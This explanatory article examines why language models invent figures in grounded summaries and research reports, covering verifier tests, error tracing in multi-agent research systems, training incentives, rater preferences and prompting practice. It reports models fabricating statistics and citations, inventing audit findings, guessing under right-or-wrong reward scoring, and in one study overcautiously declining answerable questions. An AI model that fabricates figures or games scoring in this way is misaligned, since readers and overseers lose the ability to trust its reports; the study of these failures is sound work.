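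A verifier based on Claude Opus 5.5 had the opposite weakness. Given the best-matching entries for each number, it passed 95% of the supported numbers but also 19 of the 47 misplaced ones. The checker passed only seven of the 53 unsupported numbers. In the 129 results the researchers had not used for tuning, 52 numbers passed both methods, and 51 of those were supported.

The sources in this study were result files that the agents had produced and labeled themselves, not documents supplied to them. An annual report usually has fewer numbers and clearer headings, so the share of misplaced figures could be different. The checker might also need changes, because it ignores whole numbers and would skip the made-up company's $412 million.

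### Errors passed from one agent to the next

A deep research system can introduce a wrong figure several steps before it appears in the report. Hirsch and colleagues applied the fifth test to Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, which are all open source. In all three, a search step condenses web pages, researcher agents write notes from the results, and an orchestrator writes the final report.

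The method judges each agent only against the material it received. An agent that faithfully repeats a false note has made no error of its own. GPT-5 mini compares each sentence with the agent's input and sorts mistakes into four types:

- *Hallucination*: the input does not fully support the sentence.
- *Uncited input reliance*: the input supports the sentence, but only with the help of material that had no citation.
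- *Uncited output*: the agent used cited material and left out the citation.
- *Insufficient citations*: the agent gave some citations but not all the ones the sentence needs.

A hallucinated figure has no support in anything the agent saw. A figure of the other three types may be correct, but a reader can't fully trace it.

Hirsch and colleagues ran the systems on 20 questions and tested 110 to 200 sentences or extracts for each step. The table shows the share with any of these mistakes. An extract counts as a mistake if cutting it out of its page removed context it needed.

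| Step | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summary of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summary of several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| First draft of report | – | 61.6% | – |
| Final writer | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Condensing a single page was by far the safest step. Combining several pages looks much riskier, but different models wrote the summaries, which may explain some of the difference. The 62% is for answers from a commercial search service that AI-Q uses. The choice of model clearly matters. TrajectoryKit, which uses a small open model (gpt-oss-20b) at every step, had about 16 times MS-Agent's error rate on one-page summaries.

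The method traces an error in the finished report by starting at the final writer and working backwards until it finds a step whose output doesn't match its input. It attributed 84.7% of AI-Q's errors, 52.6% of MS-Agent's and all of TrajectoryKit's to the final writer. These shares may exaggerate the final writer's role, because the search stops at the first fault it finds. If a researcher agent invented a figure and the final writer then dropped its citation, the method would attribute the error only to the final writer.

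The systems also made different kinds of errors. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports and 11% in MS-Agent's, and most of the rest were citation mistakes. In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95% were hallucinations. TrajectoryKit repeatedly invented precise statistics and attributed them to real sources that didn't contain them.

Checking only the last step can miss the error, as a case from AI-Q shows. A researcher agent wrote in a note that infrastructure made up 6–7% of the assets of large public-pension investors and about 9% for public pension reserve funds. It cited an OECD survey, but the figures had come from other documents and the survey did not support them. The final writer copied the figures and the citation, so its sentence matches the note exactly, and only checking the note against its own sources reveals the mistake.

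Hirsch and colleagues used these results to make two changes to AI-Q and tested them separately on 50 questions. The first replaced the researcher agents' notes with raw extracts from the cited pages, since extracts were the most reliable material in the system. The second instructed the final writer not to use uncited information.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
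|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes require little extra work, and neither noticeably affected quality, but the gains are uncertain. Each recall score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so a rise of 5 points could be due to chance. The rise in precision from using extracts is somewhat more certain. The instruction did seem to work as intended, because missing citations fell from 48% to 13% of the errors traced to the final writer.

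The study left out tables, where many reports put most of their figures. To trace a figure in a table, a tester can turn the cell into a sentence, such as "The European division's revenue in 2025 was $96 million", and then follow that sentence back through the steps.

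## Why training favours a complete account over a gap

Tracing a figure back through a system shows where it entered the text, but not why the model wrote one when the source had none and a vaguer sentence would have been accurate. The most likely reasons lie in training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, it learns to imitate a smaller set of example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from an answer key, human raters or another model. All of these stages can favour a figure over a gap, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

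### Figures that belong to the genre

Results announcements usually give revenue, growth and margins, so a model that has read thousands of them learns to expect such figures. How strongly it expects one depends on the training penalty, which for each token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that 80% of announcements that mention better margins go on to give a percentage, and 20% don't. If the model gives probability p to a percentage, its average penalty is

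−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 0.8. The best-trained model therefore reproduces the habit of the genre. Nothing in the penalty depends on whether the writer had a source for the number. The people who wrote those announcements had the company's accounts, but a model that summarises the made-up company has only four sentences.

Setting the temperature to zero can strengthen the habit, because the program then always picks the most likely continuation. A figure that appeared in 80% of the announcements would appear in every summary. This is a simplification, because a model can also learn that the figures in a summary come from the text above it.

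Getting the digits right is a separate problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a pretrained model will get many facts wrong even if every sentence in its training text is true. The paper uses the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. It proves that the model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice this classifier's error rate. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the model's error rate is at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If that share is 20%, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

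A small company's operating margin is much like a birthday in this respect. But the theorem assumes that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, and it would not apply to a model that always answered "I don't know". It helps explain why a figure from memory is often wrong, but not why the model gives one instead of leaving a gap.

### Examples that say more than their sources

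Fine-tuning a model to summarise requires source texts paired with targets that the model should learn to write from them. Many pairs come from existing writing, and the person who wrote the target often knew more than the source contains. For example, a sports reporter who watched a game can mention an injury that the table of scores leaves out. Wiseman and colleagues worked on this problem in basketball reports in 2017, and Maynez and colleagues worked on it in news summaries in 2020.

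Suppose a developer trains a model on short passages about companies, each paired with a summary by an analyst who had read the full annual report. Many of the summaries give an operating margin that isn't in the passage, so the model can learn only that a good summary contains one and roughly what values margins take.

People often add unsupported material when they write from sources. *Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) analysed 21,445 human replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of conversations about encyclopedia topics. Annotators had found unsupported content in 18,593 of them, or 87%. The sample consists of replies that the annotators later rewrote, so the share in the full dataset may be lower. Even so, a model trained on the original replies would have been trained on thousands of examples in which the expected answer went beyond its source.

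### What tuning on financial text did to one model

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tested how learning the style of financial writing affects a model. They fine-tuned two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model that could already follow instructions. They trained one on 1,000 synthetic examples of summaries, key points and risk factors in the style of financial reports, and the other on the same kind of material plus 500 questions about financial concepts and 2,000 calculations.

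Each version then summarised 240 passages, of which 160 were synthetic and 80 came from real 10-K filings, the annual reports that American companies file with their regulator. Half the passages contained no absolute amounts, although some gave percentages. An automatic detector flagged any summary with a currency amount that it couldn't trace to the passage.

| Passages | Untuned | Tuned on financial language | Tuned on language, concepts and arithmetic |
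|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no amounts (80) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Real filings, no amounts (40) | 2.5% | 90% | 70% |
| Synthetic, with amounts (80) | 0% | 59% | 95% |
| Real filings, with amounts (40) | 35% | 90% | 85% |

The untuned model wrote a currency figure in one of 120 summaries of passages without amounts, while the model tuned on financial language did so in 116.

The tuned models reused the same phrases for unrelated passages. "Operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the summaries from the model tuned on language alone, and "USD 3.3 billion" in 37%. The model with arithmetic training wrote "USD 1011 million" in half of its summaries. The untuned model used none of these phrases. One excerpt from an Nvidia filing attributed a 142% rise in data centre revenue to strong demand. The untuned model repeated the 142%. The language-tuned model left it out and reported revenue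 of $1.3 billion, growth of 13%, operating cash flow of $1,038 million and a fall in operating income.

Li and Liu set the temperature to zero, which may partly explain the repetition. If a passage doesn't indicate the size of a company's cash flow, the most likely digits will be similar every time. Many of the recurring amounts also start with a 1, which fits the bias towards small digits that Shao and colleagues found in other models.

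Poor arithmetic can't explain the invented amounts, because the untuned model got none of 50 financial calculations right yet rarely invented an amount. Li and Liu's study also doesn't show that learning arithmetic makes a model more likely to fill a gap. Li and Liu conclude that arithmetic training makes the problem worse, because it raised the overall rate from about 83% to 91%, but their table shows that the whole increase came from synthetic passages that contained amounts. On passages without amounts, the rate fell from 97% to 90%.

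The comparison also mixes the type of training with its quantity, since the model with arithmetic training was trained on 3,500 examples instead of 1,000. Li and Liu trained another model on 3,500 language examples to separate the two, and its rate was lower, at 65%. But that model kept repeating one sentence in all 27 synthetic cases they inspected, which left it less room to invent anything.

Some of the paper's numbers are unreliable. The abstract gives a rate of 98% for the model with arithmetic training, but the tables give 91%. The detector also flags some supported figures. Two people checked 200 summaries and agreed that 54 were clean, but the detector had flagged seven of those. Six of the seven came from the untuned model, which had correctly copied amounts from real filings. Correct copying of this kind accounts for most of the 35% in the table. These false alarms make the untuned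 model look worse than it was, so they don't explain the contrast between the models. On passages without amounts, the detector has little room for error, because any currency figure there is unsupported.

The central result is therefore convincing for this model. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, a model that had nearly always left gaps nearly always filled them. It is less clear how far this applies to other models, because this one is small and its training examples were synthetic and uniform. The result is also evidence that the genre alone isn't the cause, since the untuned model left the gaps even though its pretraining data presumably included plenty of financial text.

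Li and Liu do not establish how the tuned models learned their stock phrases. The example summaries may have contained amounts that their sources lacked. Or every source may have contained amounts, so the training data had no cases where the models should leave them out. Developers would need to fix the first problem by removing unsupported amounts from the example summaries, and the second by adding sources that lack amounts.

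On Li and Liu's five-point automatic score, tuning raised the quality of extracted key points from 3.8 to 4.9, but the score for summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6. A developer who tested only the key points would have concluded that the tuned model was better.

### How scoring rewards a guess

Many benchmarks give one mark for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "the source does not say", which scores zero. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam in which students bluff because a blank earns nothing. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

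A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer loses k marks, the expected score of a guess is

p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero only if p is greater than k / (1 + k). With a penalty of 3, answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence. To set a confidence threshold t, the tester charges t / (1 − t) marks for an error, which is 1 mark for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

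| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −2.80 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

A guess at the made-up company's operating margin, to a tenth of a percentage point, might have a 5% chance of being right. On average, that guess gains 0.05 marks if wrong answers carry no penalty, but loses 2.8 marks if each wrong answer loses three.

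Kalai and colleagues point out that even when a model can search, right-or-wrong scoring favours a guess if the search finds no clear answer. T2-RAGBench, for example, marks a model wrong for correctly stating that its passages don't contain a figure.

A test with only answerable questions never rewards a model for noticing that a figure is missing. Adding trap questions, where the source lacks the figure, can make abstaining the better choice even without a penalty for wrong answers, provided the test gives a mark for recognising the gap. Let u be the probability, given what the model has read, that the source lacks the figure, and let c be the chance of answering correctly if the figure is there. The expected score is u for abstaining and (1 − u) × c for answering. If c is 90%, abstaining is better once u passes about 47%.

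These calculations show which strategy would score best, but not that models learn it. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, put much of the blame on public benchmarks, but developers also choose their own training rewards. Some public tests also penalise unsupported claims. FACTS Grounding, for instance, fails a whole response for one such claim, although it also fails responses that dodge the request.

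Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested the effect directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". They then asked the models unanswerable questions. The models declined to answer between 0% and 16% of them, depending on the model and question set. In some cases, refusals had fallen by more than 80% from their level before training.

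One of their examples closely resembles an invented margin. Someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a board and erases one. The question gives the average of the remaining numbers, but not enough information to work out which one is missing. The trained model supplied its own figure of 18 for how many numbers there had been, then did the algebra correctly and answered 37.

The scoring rule is probably the cause, because three of the four models declined to answer most unanswerable questions when the researchers replaced a tenth of the training problems with ones that rewarded a refusal. The researchers tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on maths and general factual questions, without giving them documents. The results show that a scoring rule of this kind can make a model less willing to leave a gap, but not how much of the effect remains in a commercial model after many other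 kinds of training.

Models don't always guess when they are unsure. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, with the option to abstain but no instruction about how sure it should be. The model tended to answer when its confidence was above about 39% and to abstain below that. By the formula above, this threshold is optimal for a test that deducts about 0.6 marks for an error. Under pure right-or-wrong scoring the threshold would be zero, so the model had learned some caution. But 39% is far too low for a financial report, where a reader would expect nearly every figure to be right. The model abstained more often when told to use a higher threshold, which suggests that at least some of the problem is its default threshold rather than an inability to abstain.

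### What raters and model judges prefer

For open-ended writing, developers often have no answer key. Instead, raters compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then favours answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters like detailed answers and can't tell which details are invented, this process will reward invented details.

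*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that this is why models state things they can't know. In one example, a user asks for the current time in Tokyo. The model answers 3:47 PM, and admits that it has no access to live data only when the user challenges it. The model clearly fills a gap with a figure here, but the example can't show which part of training caused it, so supporting the argument requires evidence about what raters choose.

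*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,600 votes from users who compared two anonymous answers from models with web search. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method, to estimate how the features of an answer changed its chance of winning. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, the one that scores a unit higher on a feature's normalised scale wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^−β), where β is the feature's coefficient.

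The coefficient for length was 0.334, which raises a response's chance of winning a vote from 50% to 58%. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, which raises it to 55%. In a sample of about 800 conversations, a model checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. Voters rewarded irrelevant citations (0.27) almost as much as citations that supported their claims (0.29), and both coefficients correspond to a chance of about 57%.

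These are correlations, and longer answers may have been better in other ways. The correlation with length was also less than half as large for simple factual questions, at 0.156. Someone who asks only for a company's revenue seems less impressed by a long answer than someone who asks for an analysis.

Expert raters behaved differently. *SciArena* (2025) collected researchers' votes on answers to scientific questions. Supporting citations helped an answer (0.155), irrelevant ones hurt it, and length (0.141) mattered less than in Search Arena. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons, accounting for length, content and which models wrote the answers. An answer with more varied sources was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win for each standard deviation of difference, but one with more citations in total was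 3.5 points less likely. Whether people prefer more citations therefore depends on who is rating and probably on whether they look at the sources.

Developers increasingly use models as raters, so the models' preferences matter too. Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs to four open models, without the cited documents. The effect of citation counts varied by model. Two showed no significant preference, and one, Skywork, was 12.8 points less likely to choose the answer with more citations. But all four favoured answers with content that the other answer lacked, much more strongly than people did.

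That preference is the most relevant one here. Suppose one summary of the made-up company says only that managers reported better margins, and another adds that the operating margin rose to 11.3%. A judge that can't see the source can't tell that the figure is invented, so the second summary looks more informative.

Even a judge that sees the evidence may give too much credit to precise numbers. Pradhan and Goley (*Trust, but Don't Verify*, 2026) gave six models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a quantity, such as a company's customer retention rate. One source sometimes described a sound method but gave statistics that could not be true. In one case it reported retention of 49% with a 95% confidence interval from 48.97% to 49.03%. With the stated sample of 2,400, the interval should be about four points wide.

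The researchers measured each source's influence as (ŷ − c) / (a − c), where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the figure from the source in question and c is the average of the other sources. A score of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it followed the source in question. In the retention example, the other sources averaged about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the narrow interval suspicious in its reasoning but still suggested 52% to 55%, a score of 0.82 to 0.91.

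Across the models, adding impossible statistics to a sound description of a method produced about 74% of the extra influence that valid statistics did. The models could often identify the flaw when given the claim alone. All six nearly always caught the impossible retention interval, but they seldom caught a subtler error in a marketing example. Prompts that told the models to check the statistics made some of them more sceptical of valid statistics as well as impossible ones.

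Much of a source's persuasiveness came from the description of its method. When the researchers asked which source was most credible, the models chose the one with a sound method and no statistics in 62% to 98% of cases, compared with 7% to 36% for a bare claim. Adding impossible statistics raised the share for four models and lowered it for two. Precision made a source more persuasive on average, but less than one might infer from the 74% alone.

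Pradhan and Goley tested how models read sources, not how they rate answers. A model that treats an impossible interval in a source as credible may well do the same with an invented margin in a summary, but this is an inference. None of these preference studies asked raters to choose between an answer with an invented figure and one that openly left a gap, though that comparison would most directly test the pressure to give a complete account.

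### Does a figure appear because it fits the story?

The invented margin in the made-up company's summary completes a story of rising sales and closed plants. The model may therefore also write the figure because it fits this particular passage, and not just because such reports usually include one.

Sui and colleagues propose something similar. They argue that unsupported content reflects a tendency to turn incomplete information into a coherent narrative, as people do. To test this, they used a classifier trained on Reddit posts to score replies from 0 to 1 for how much they resembled a story. Unsupported replies had higher average scores than supported ones in all three collections they examined:

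| Collection | Who wrote the unsupported replies | Unsupported | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial (from Wizard of Wikipedia) | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

The difference is smallest, at about a tenth of a standard deviation, in HaluEval, the only collection whose unsupported replies all came from a language model. In FaithDial, the "supported" group also includes generic and uncooperative replies, which are unlikely to read like stories whether or not they are accurate. The study didn't look at numbers, and a correlation between story-like writing and unsupported replies can't show that the story came before the unsupported claims.

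*Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) describes a closer case. A model had to say how often a service departed, and the correct answer was every 60 minutes. It answered every 20 to 30 minutes, then listed an extra departure time that wasn't in the data. The paper suggests the model may have done this to justify its answer. The invented time fits what the model had just written, and the explanation is consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding that unsupported passages depend heavily on a model's own earlier words. But this is only one example, and fitting a figure to an answer is narrower than completing a story.

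Li and Liu's results count against the broader version. The Nvidia passage described rapid growth and strong demand, but the tuned model added modest growth and a fall in operating income. Those figures are typical of financial reports but don't fit this one. The figures that model added seem to have depended on the genre and very little on the passage.

The story explanation is therefore plausible but unproven as a separate cause. An experiment could separate it from the genre by comparing two versions of a results announcement that omit the operating margin, one describing rising sales and lower costs and the other falling sales and higher costs. If the genre is responsible, the model should invent a margin about equally often in both. If the story matters, the invented margins should show a rise in the first version and a fall in the second, and they should be rarer when the passage gives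 no hint about profitability.

The same sentence could have other causes. The model may have learned the company's real margin in training. It may have taken 11.3% from another company or year in a longer source. Such misattribution seems to account for most of the unsupported numbers in *Beyond fabrication*. Or the user may have asked for a margin, for example by supplying a template with a cell for it.

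It is also possible that the model could detect that the figure was missing but didn't use that information while writing. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that persist whatever the prompt from errors a model makes even though it can answer an equivalent question correctly. A tester can check which applies by asking the same model, in a new conversation, whether the passage gives an operating margin. If the answer is no, the model can recognise the gap, and the fault lies in how it writes the summary. If the answer is yes, with a figure of 11.3%, the model has misread the source, and rewarding it for admitting uncertainty may do little good.

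## How to choose the documents and word the instructions

Most people who write with a language model can't retrain it, but they can choose its sources and word its instructions. The sources come first, because no instruction can make the model find an operating margin in a passage that doesn't contain one.

### Check that the sources contain the answer

A source can be relevant to a question without answering it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question that asks which laboratory had the room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error code was named after. A passage on what causes the error is clearly relevant but doesn't name a laboratory, while a passage that mentions Room 404 at CERN answers the question.

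The example illustrates a concept that Joren, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Sufficient Context* (2024). Sources are sufficient for a question if a plausible, definite answer follows from them. The answer doesn't have to be true, and you can apply the test without knowing the correct answer. The company passage is sufficient for "How fast did revenue grow in 2025?", because the answer can be calculated from it, but not for "What was the operating margin?". Unresolved ambiguity also makes sources insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali's train from Paris to Marseille would settle it.

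A model can apply this test before it starts writing. Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a question and its sources, and told it to list the smaller questions it would have to settle, including hidden assumptions and arithmetic, then answer them and give a verdict. On 115 human-labelled examples, the verdict was right 93% of the time with a worked example in the prompt and 87% without one. Checking whether the sources contained the known correct answer gave the right verdict 81% of the time.

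The same examples show what happens when a model writes without such a check.

| Model | Sources sufficient: wrong | Sources insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 54% | 37% | 10% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25% | 56% | 35% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 62% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 73% | 19% | 8% |

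Only 52 of the examples had insufficient sources, so small differences between models mean little. The answers in the last column are also failures for anyone who needs supported figures, because they did not come from the sources.

Insufficient passages can be worse than none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without passages but on only 52% with them. Some of that drop is desirable, since many of the passages did contain the answer. More worryingly, Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma's wrong answers rose from 10% with no passages to 66% with insufficient ones. The 10% seems to cover a whole dataset and the 66% only the questions with insufficient passages. Those questions may be harder, so the true effect is probably smaller. The prompt also told models to use only the passages and didn't mention that they could abstain.

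Joren and colleagues then used the sufficiency verdict to decide when a model should answer. They combined it with the model's own estimate of its chance of being right to predict the risk of error, and had the system abstain when that risk passed a threshold. In many cases, this raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points over using the model's confidence alone, with the same share of questions answered. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained over 5 points when it answered about 70% of one set of questions, but Gemma did not improve on another set.

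The researchers decided against having models abstain whenever the sources were insufficient, because large models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly on standard datasets. Their decision makes sense if the goal is a correct answer, but always abstaining in these cases suits grounded reports better because every figure has to rest on a source.

Newer results suggest that telling the writing model to notice gaps in the documents is a poor substitute for a separate check. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40% to 99% of the 300 questions with insufficient evidence. But Qwen3-14B, one of the two most careful models, also refused 27% of the questions it could have answered.

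Their own checker, which uses three small models and no generated answer, scored sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence in 84% of paired examples, while a frontier model did so in 78%. The checker takes about 37 milliseconds per question, so it is practical to run on every request.

Anyone testing such a check needs unanswerable questions that are closely related to the passage. When Chen and colleagues paired passages with unrelated questions, counting shared words identified the answerable question 99% of the time. When the unanswerable questions were ones people had written about the same passage, accuracy fell to 57%, close to chance. A question about operating margin is a good test for the company passage because the passage mentions margins but doesn't answer the question.

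The type of search matters too. A search by meaning always returns its closest passages, even if the archive has no answer, whereas a search for exact terms can return nothing. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) tested this by removing the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three datasets. It reports that a search agent using exact terms and logical conditions refused to answer 83% of the time, compared with 77% for an agent using a mixed search, and gave unsupported wrong answers 8% of the time, compared with 13%.

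A failed sufficiency check can also prompt another search. In *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026), Google describes a system that identifies what is missing and searches for it. If a doctor asks about a patient's medicines, diet and allergies and the first search finds only the medicines and diet, the system searches again for terms such as "rashes". Google reports 90% accuracy on 824 questions, but it sells the system and doesn't give a separate result for the check.

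### How much to provide at once

Even when a source contains the answer, the extract given to the model can be too short to include it. Chaganti tested this on a research agent with 4 billion parameters. The agent wrote cited briefs on 63 questions, using 400 to 1,500 characters of each source. The table shows the share of cited claims that their sources supported.

| Characters shown per source | Papers that experts had cited | Papers from the agent's search |
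|---|---|---|
| 400 | 37% | 45% |
| 800 | 51% | 55% |
| 1,200 | 52% | 57% |
| 1,500 | 58% | 58% |

Most of the gain came from the first 400 extra characters. A second automatic judge also found a clear rise, from 44% to 61% for papers from the search. The extra text added only about 235 tokens to each brief, and the running time stayed at around 45 seconds on a laptop. A 400-character excerpt contains little more than a title and the start of an abstract, so the model has to guess the rest.

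Every extract started at the beginning of its paper, so the longer ones also reached later parts. Chaganti therefore can't tell whether the amount of text or its position made the difference. The result supports showing the writer more than a snippet, and AI-Q also seemed to do better when raw extracts replaced its agents' notes. But even the longest extracts were only about 250 words, and models tend to fabricate more when their documents are longer, so the result doesn't support pasting in a whole archive.

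If you split a large collection and ask the same question of each piece, the model may invent an answer when a piece doesn't contain one. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, ran Gemini 1.5 Pro through Wikipedia pages in groups, stopping at the first group that produced an answer. This worked slightly better than giving the model 100 pages at once (57.8% against 57.2% on one dataset) and used fewer pages on average. But when a group lacked the relevant page, the model gave a false answer 54% of the time, although they had instructed it to write "Answer not found in the given context". If the errors were independent, the model would get through two such groups without a false answer only about 21% of the time. Putting the most promising pages first helped because the model then processed fewer such groups. For figures, collecting candidates from every piece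 and comparing them is safer than accepting the first answer.

Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) reported a more dramatic failure in *When Auditors Fabricate*. They planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a typo, a reversed claim and an absurd phrase, such as "dolphin choir" for "supply chain". They then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers.

| Papers | Planted errors | Errors found |
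|---|---|---|
| Two, one at a time | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| Ten, in batches of seven and three | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| 48, in six batches of eight | 144 | 4 (3%) |

In the last test, the model returned fluent tables of findings, with page numbers, supposed original wording and reasons, but no warning of any trouble. The errors it listed included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", which appear in none of the papers. These inventions match the style of the planted phrases, just as an invented operating margin matches the style of a results announcement.

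Parekh and colleagues recommend small batches, but their results don't show that batch size caused the collapse. The model found 15 of 21 errors in the batch of seven and almost none in the batches of eight, and one extra paper is unlikely to explain that difference. The model had to fetch every paper from a link, and Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that failed downloads, which would have left it with nothing to read, could produce the same result. They also ran each test only once.

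A model may return a complete report on documents it never received, so putting the text itself in the prompt is safer than supplying a link. Asking the model for an exact phrase from each document, and having a program search the document for that phrase, would have exposed all of these inventions.

### Permission to leave a gap

Permission to say that the source lacks the answer has the best evidence of the common instructions against invented figures. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models short reference texts and three-part questions, including parts the texts didn't cover. The basic prompt supplied the text without explaining how to use it. The other prompt included an instruction to answer only from the material and, if the material didn't cover a part, to "say so for that part instead of answering it from your own knowledge".

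With the basic prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the text did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. The added instruction cut those rates to 0% and 6%, or to 2% and 9% according to a stricter judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5. With the instruction, Claude Haiku did no worse on the parts the text did cover, but Llama left 7% of them unanswered. The study has only 30 cases, but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

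The added wording restricts the model to its sources and permits it to leave a gap. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested the restriction with and without that permission. All the prompts told three small models to use only the passages, and some added a rule to abstain if the passages were insufficient. When the answer was missing, the restriction alone kept most answer rates below 4%. The exception was Phi-4-mini on one dataset, where the abstention rule cut the rate from 27% to 1%. Every response also had a field for choosing between "answer" and "abstain", so the models had that option even without the rule. Giving "not stated" its own place in a form or template may therefore provide much of the benefit of the added wording.

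The rule also reduced how often models answered when the answer was present, from 92% to 79% of those questions, although just over half of the lost answers had been wrong. The rule gave limited protection against a bad source. When Setiawan planted a wrong answer in one passage, the models still answered 42% of the time with the rule, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error, so they were false even though a source supported them.

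Surprisingly, these small models nearly always abstained when the answer was missing, while models of similar size in the study by Chen and colleagues answered 55% to 83% of the questions with insufficient evidence. The most likely reason is that Setiawan removed every passage with the answer, whereas Chen and colleagues often removed one essential fact and kept most of what the question needed. A passage that mentions improved margins but gives no number is closer to what Chen and colleagues tested.

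Commercial products also respond very differently to the same instruction. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) told OpenAI's and Google's document search tools to decline when the documents lacked an answer. On 18 questions that the documents didn't answer, each asked three times, OpenAI's tool answered 22% of the time and Google's 98%. More than half of the answers from Google's tool were correct, presumably from memory, so an accuracy test would have hidden the problem. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells a competing tool, and 18 questions is a small sample, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

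*Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) tested a "Don't make it up" instruction on questions about facts hidden in very long texts. The table shows scores with and without the instruction.

| Model | Avoided inventing an answer | Found facts that were present |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 74% → 90% | 96% → 90% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87% → 91% | 99% → 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% → 87% | 98% → 98% |
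| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% → 82% | 79% → 79% |

GPT-5 mini benefited most from the instruction not to guess, but it also lost the most, with the share of facts it found falling from 89% to 72% when its context was full. The instruction may have done little for Gemini and Claude because the strict prompt still asked for the most logical answer or a reasonable inference. An instruction not to guess works better when nothing else in the prompt encourages guessing.

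Some models are overcautious in general. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 26% of the questions for which it had enough information. An answer of "not stated" therefore needs checking too, especially if the figure matters.

Telling the model it may leave a gap does little to prevent a smaller error, making a source sound more certain than it is. In one of Mohammadi's examples, a text said that most programmes required a test score of 6.5, and the answer gave 6.5 as the required score. Even with the better prompt, 17% of Claude's answers on covered parts and 19% of Llama's had an added claim of some kind, according to the stricter judge. Asking the model to keep words such as "most", "about" and "managers said" is sensible, but Mohammadi didn't test it.

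### Quotations, citations and length

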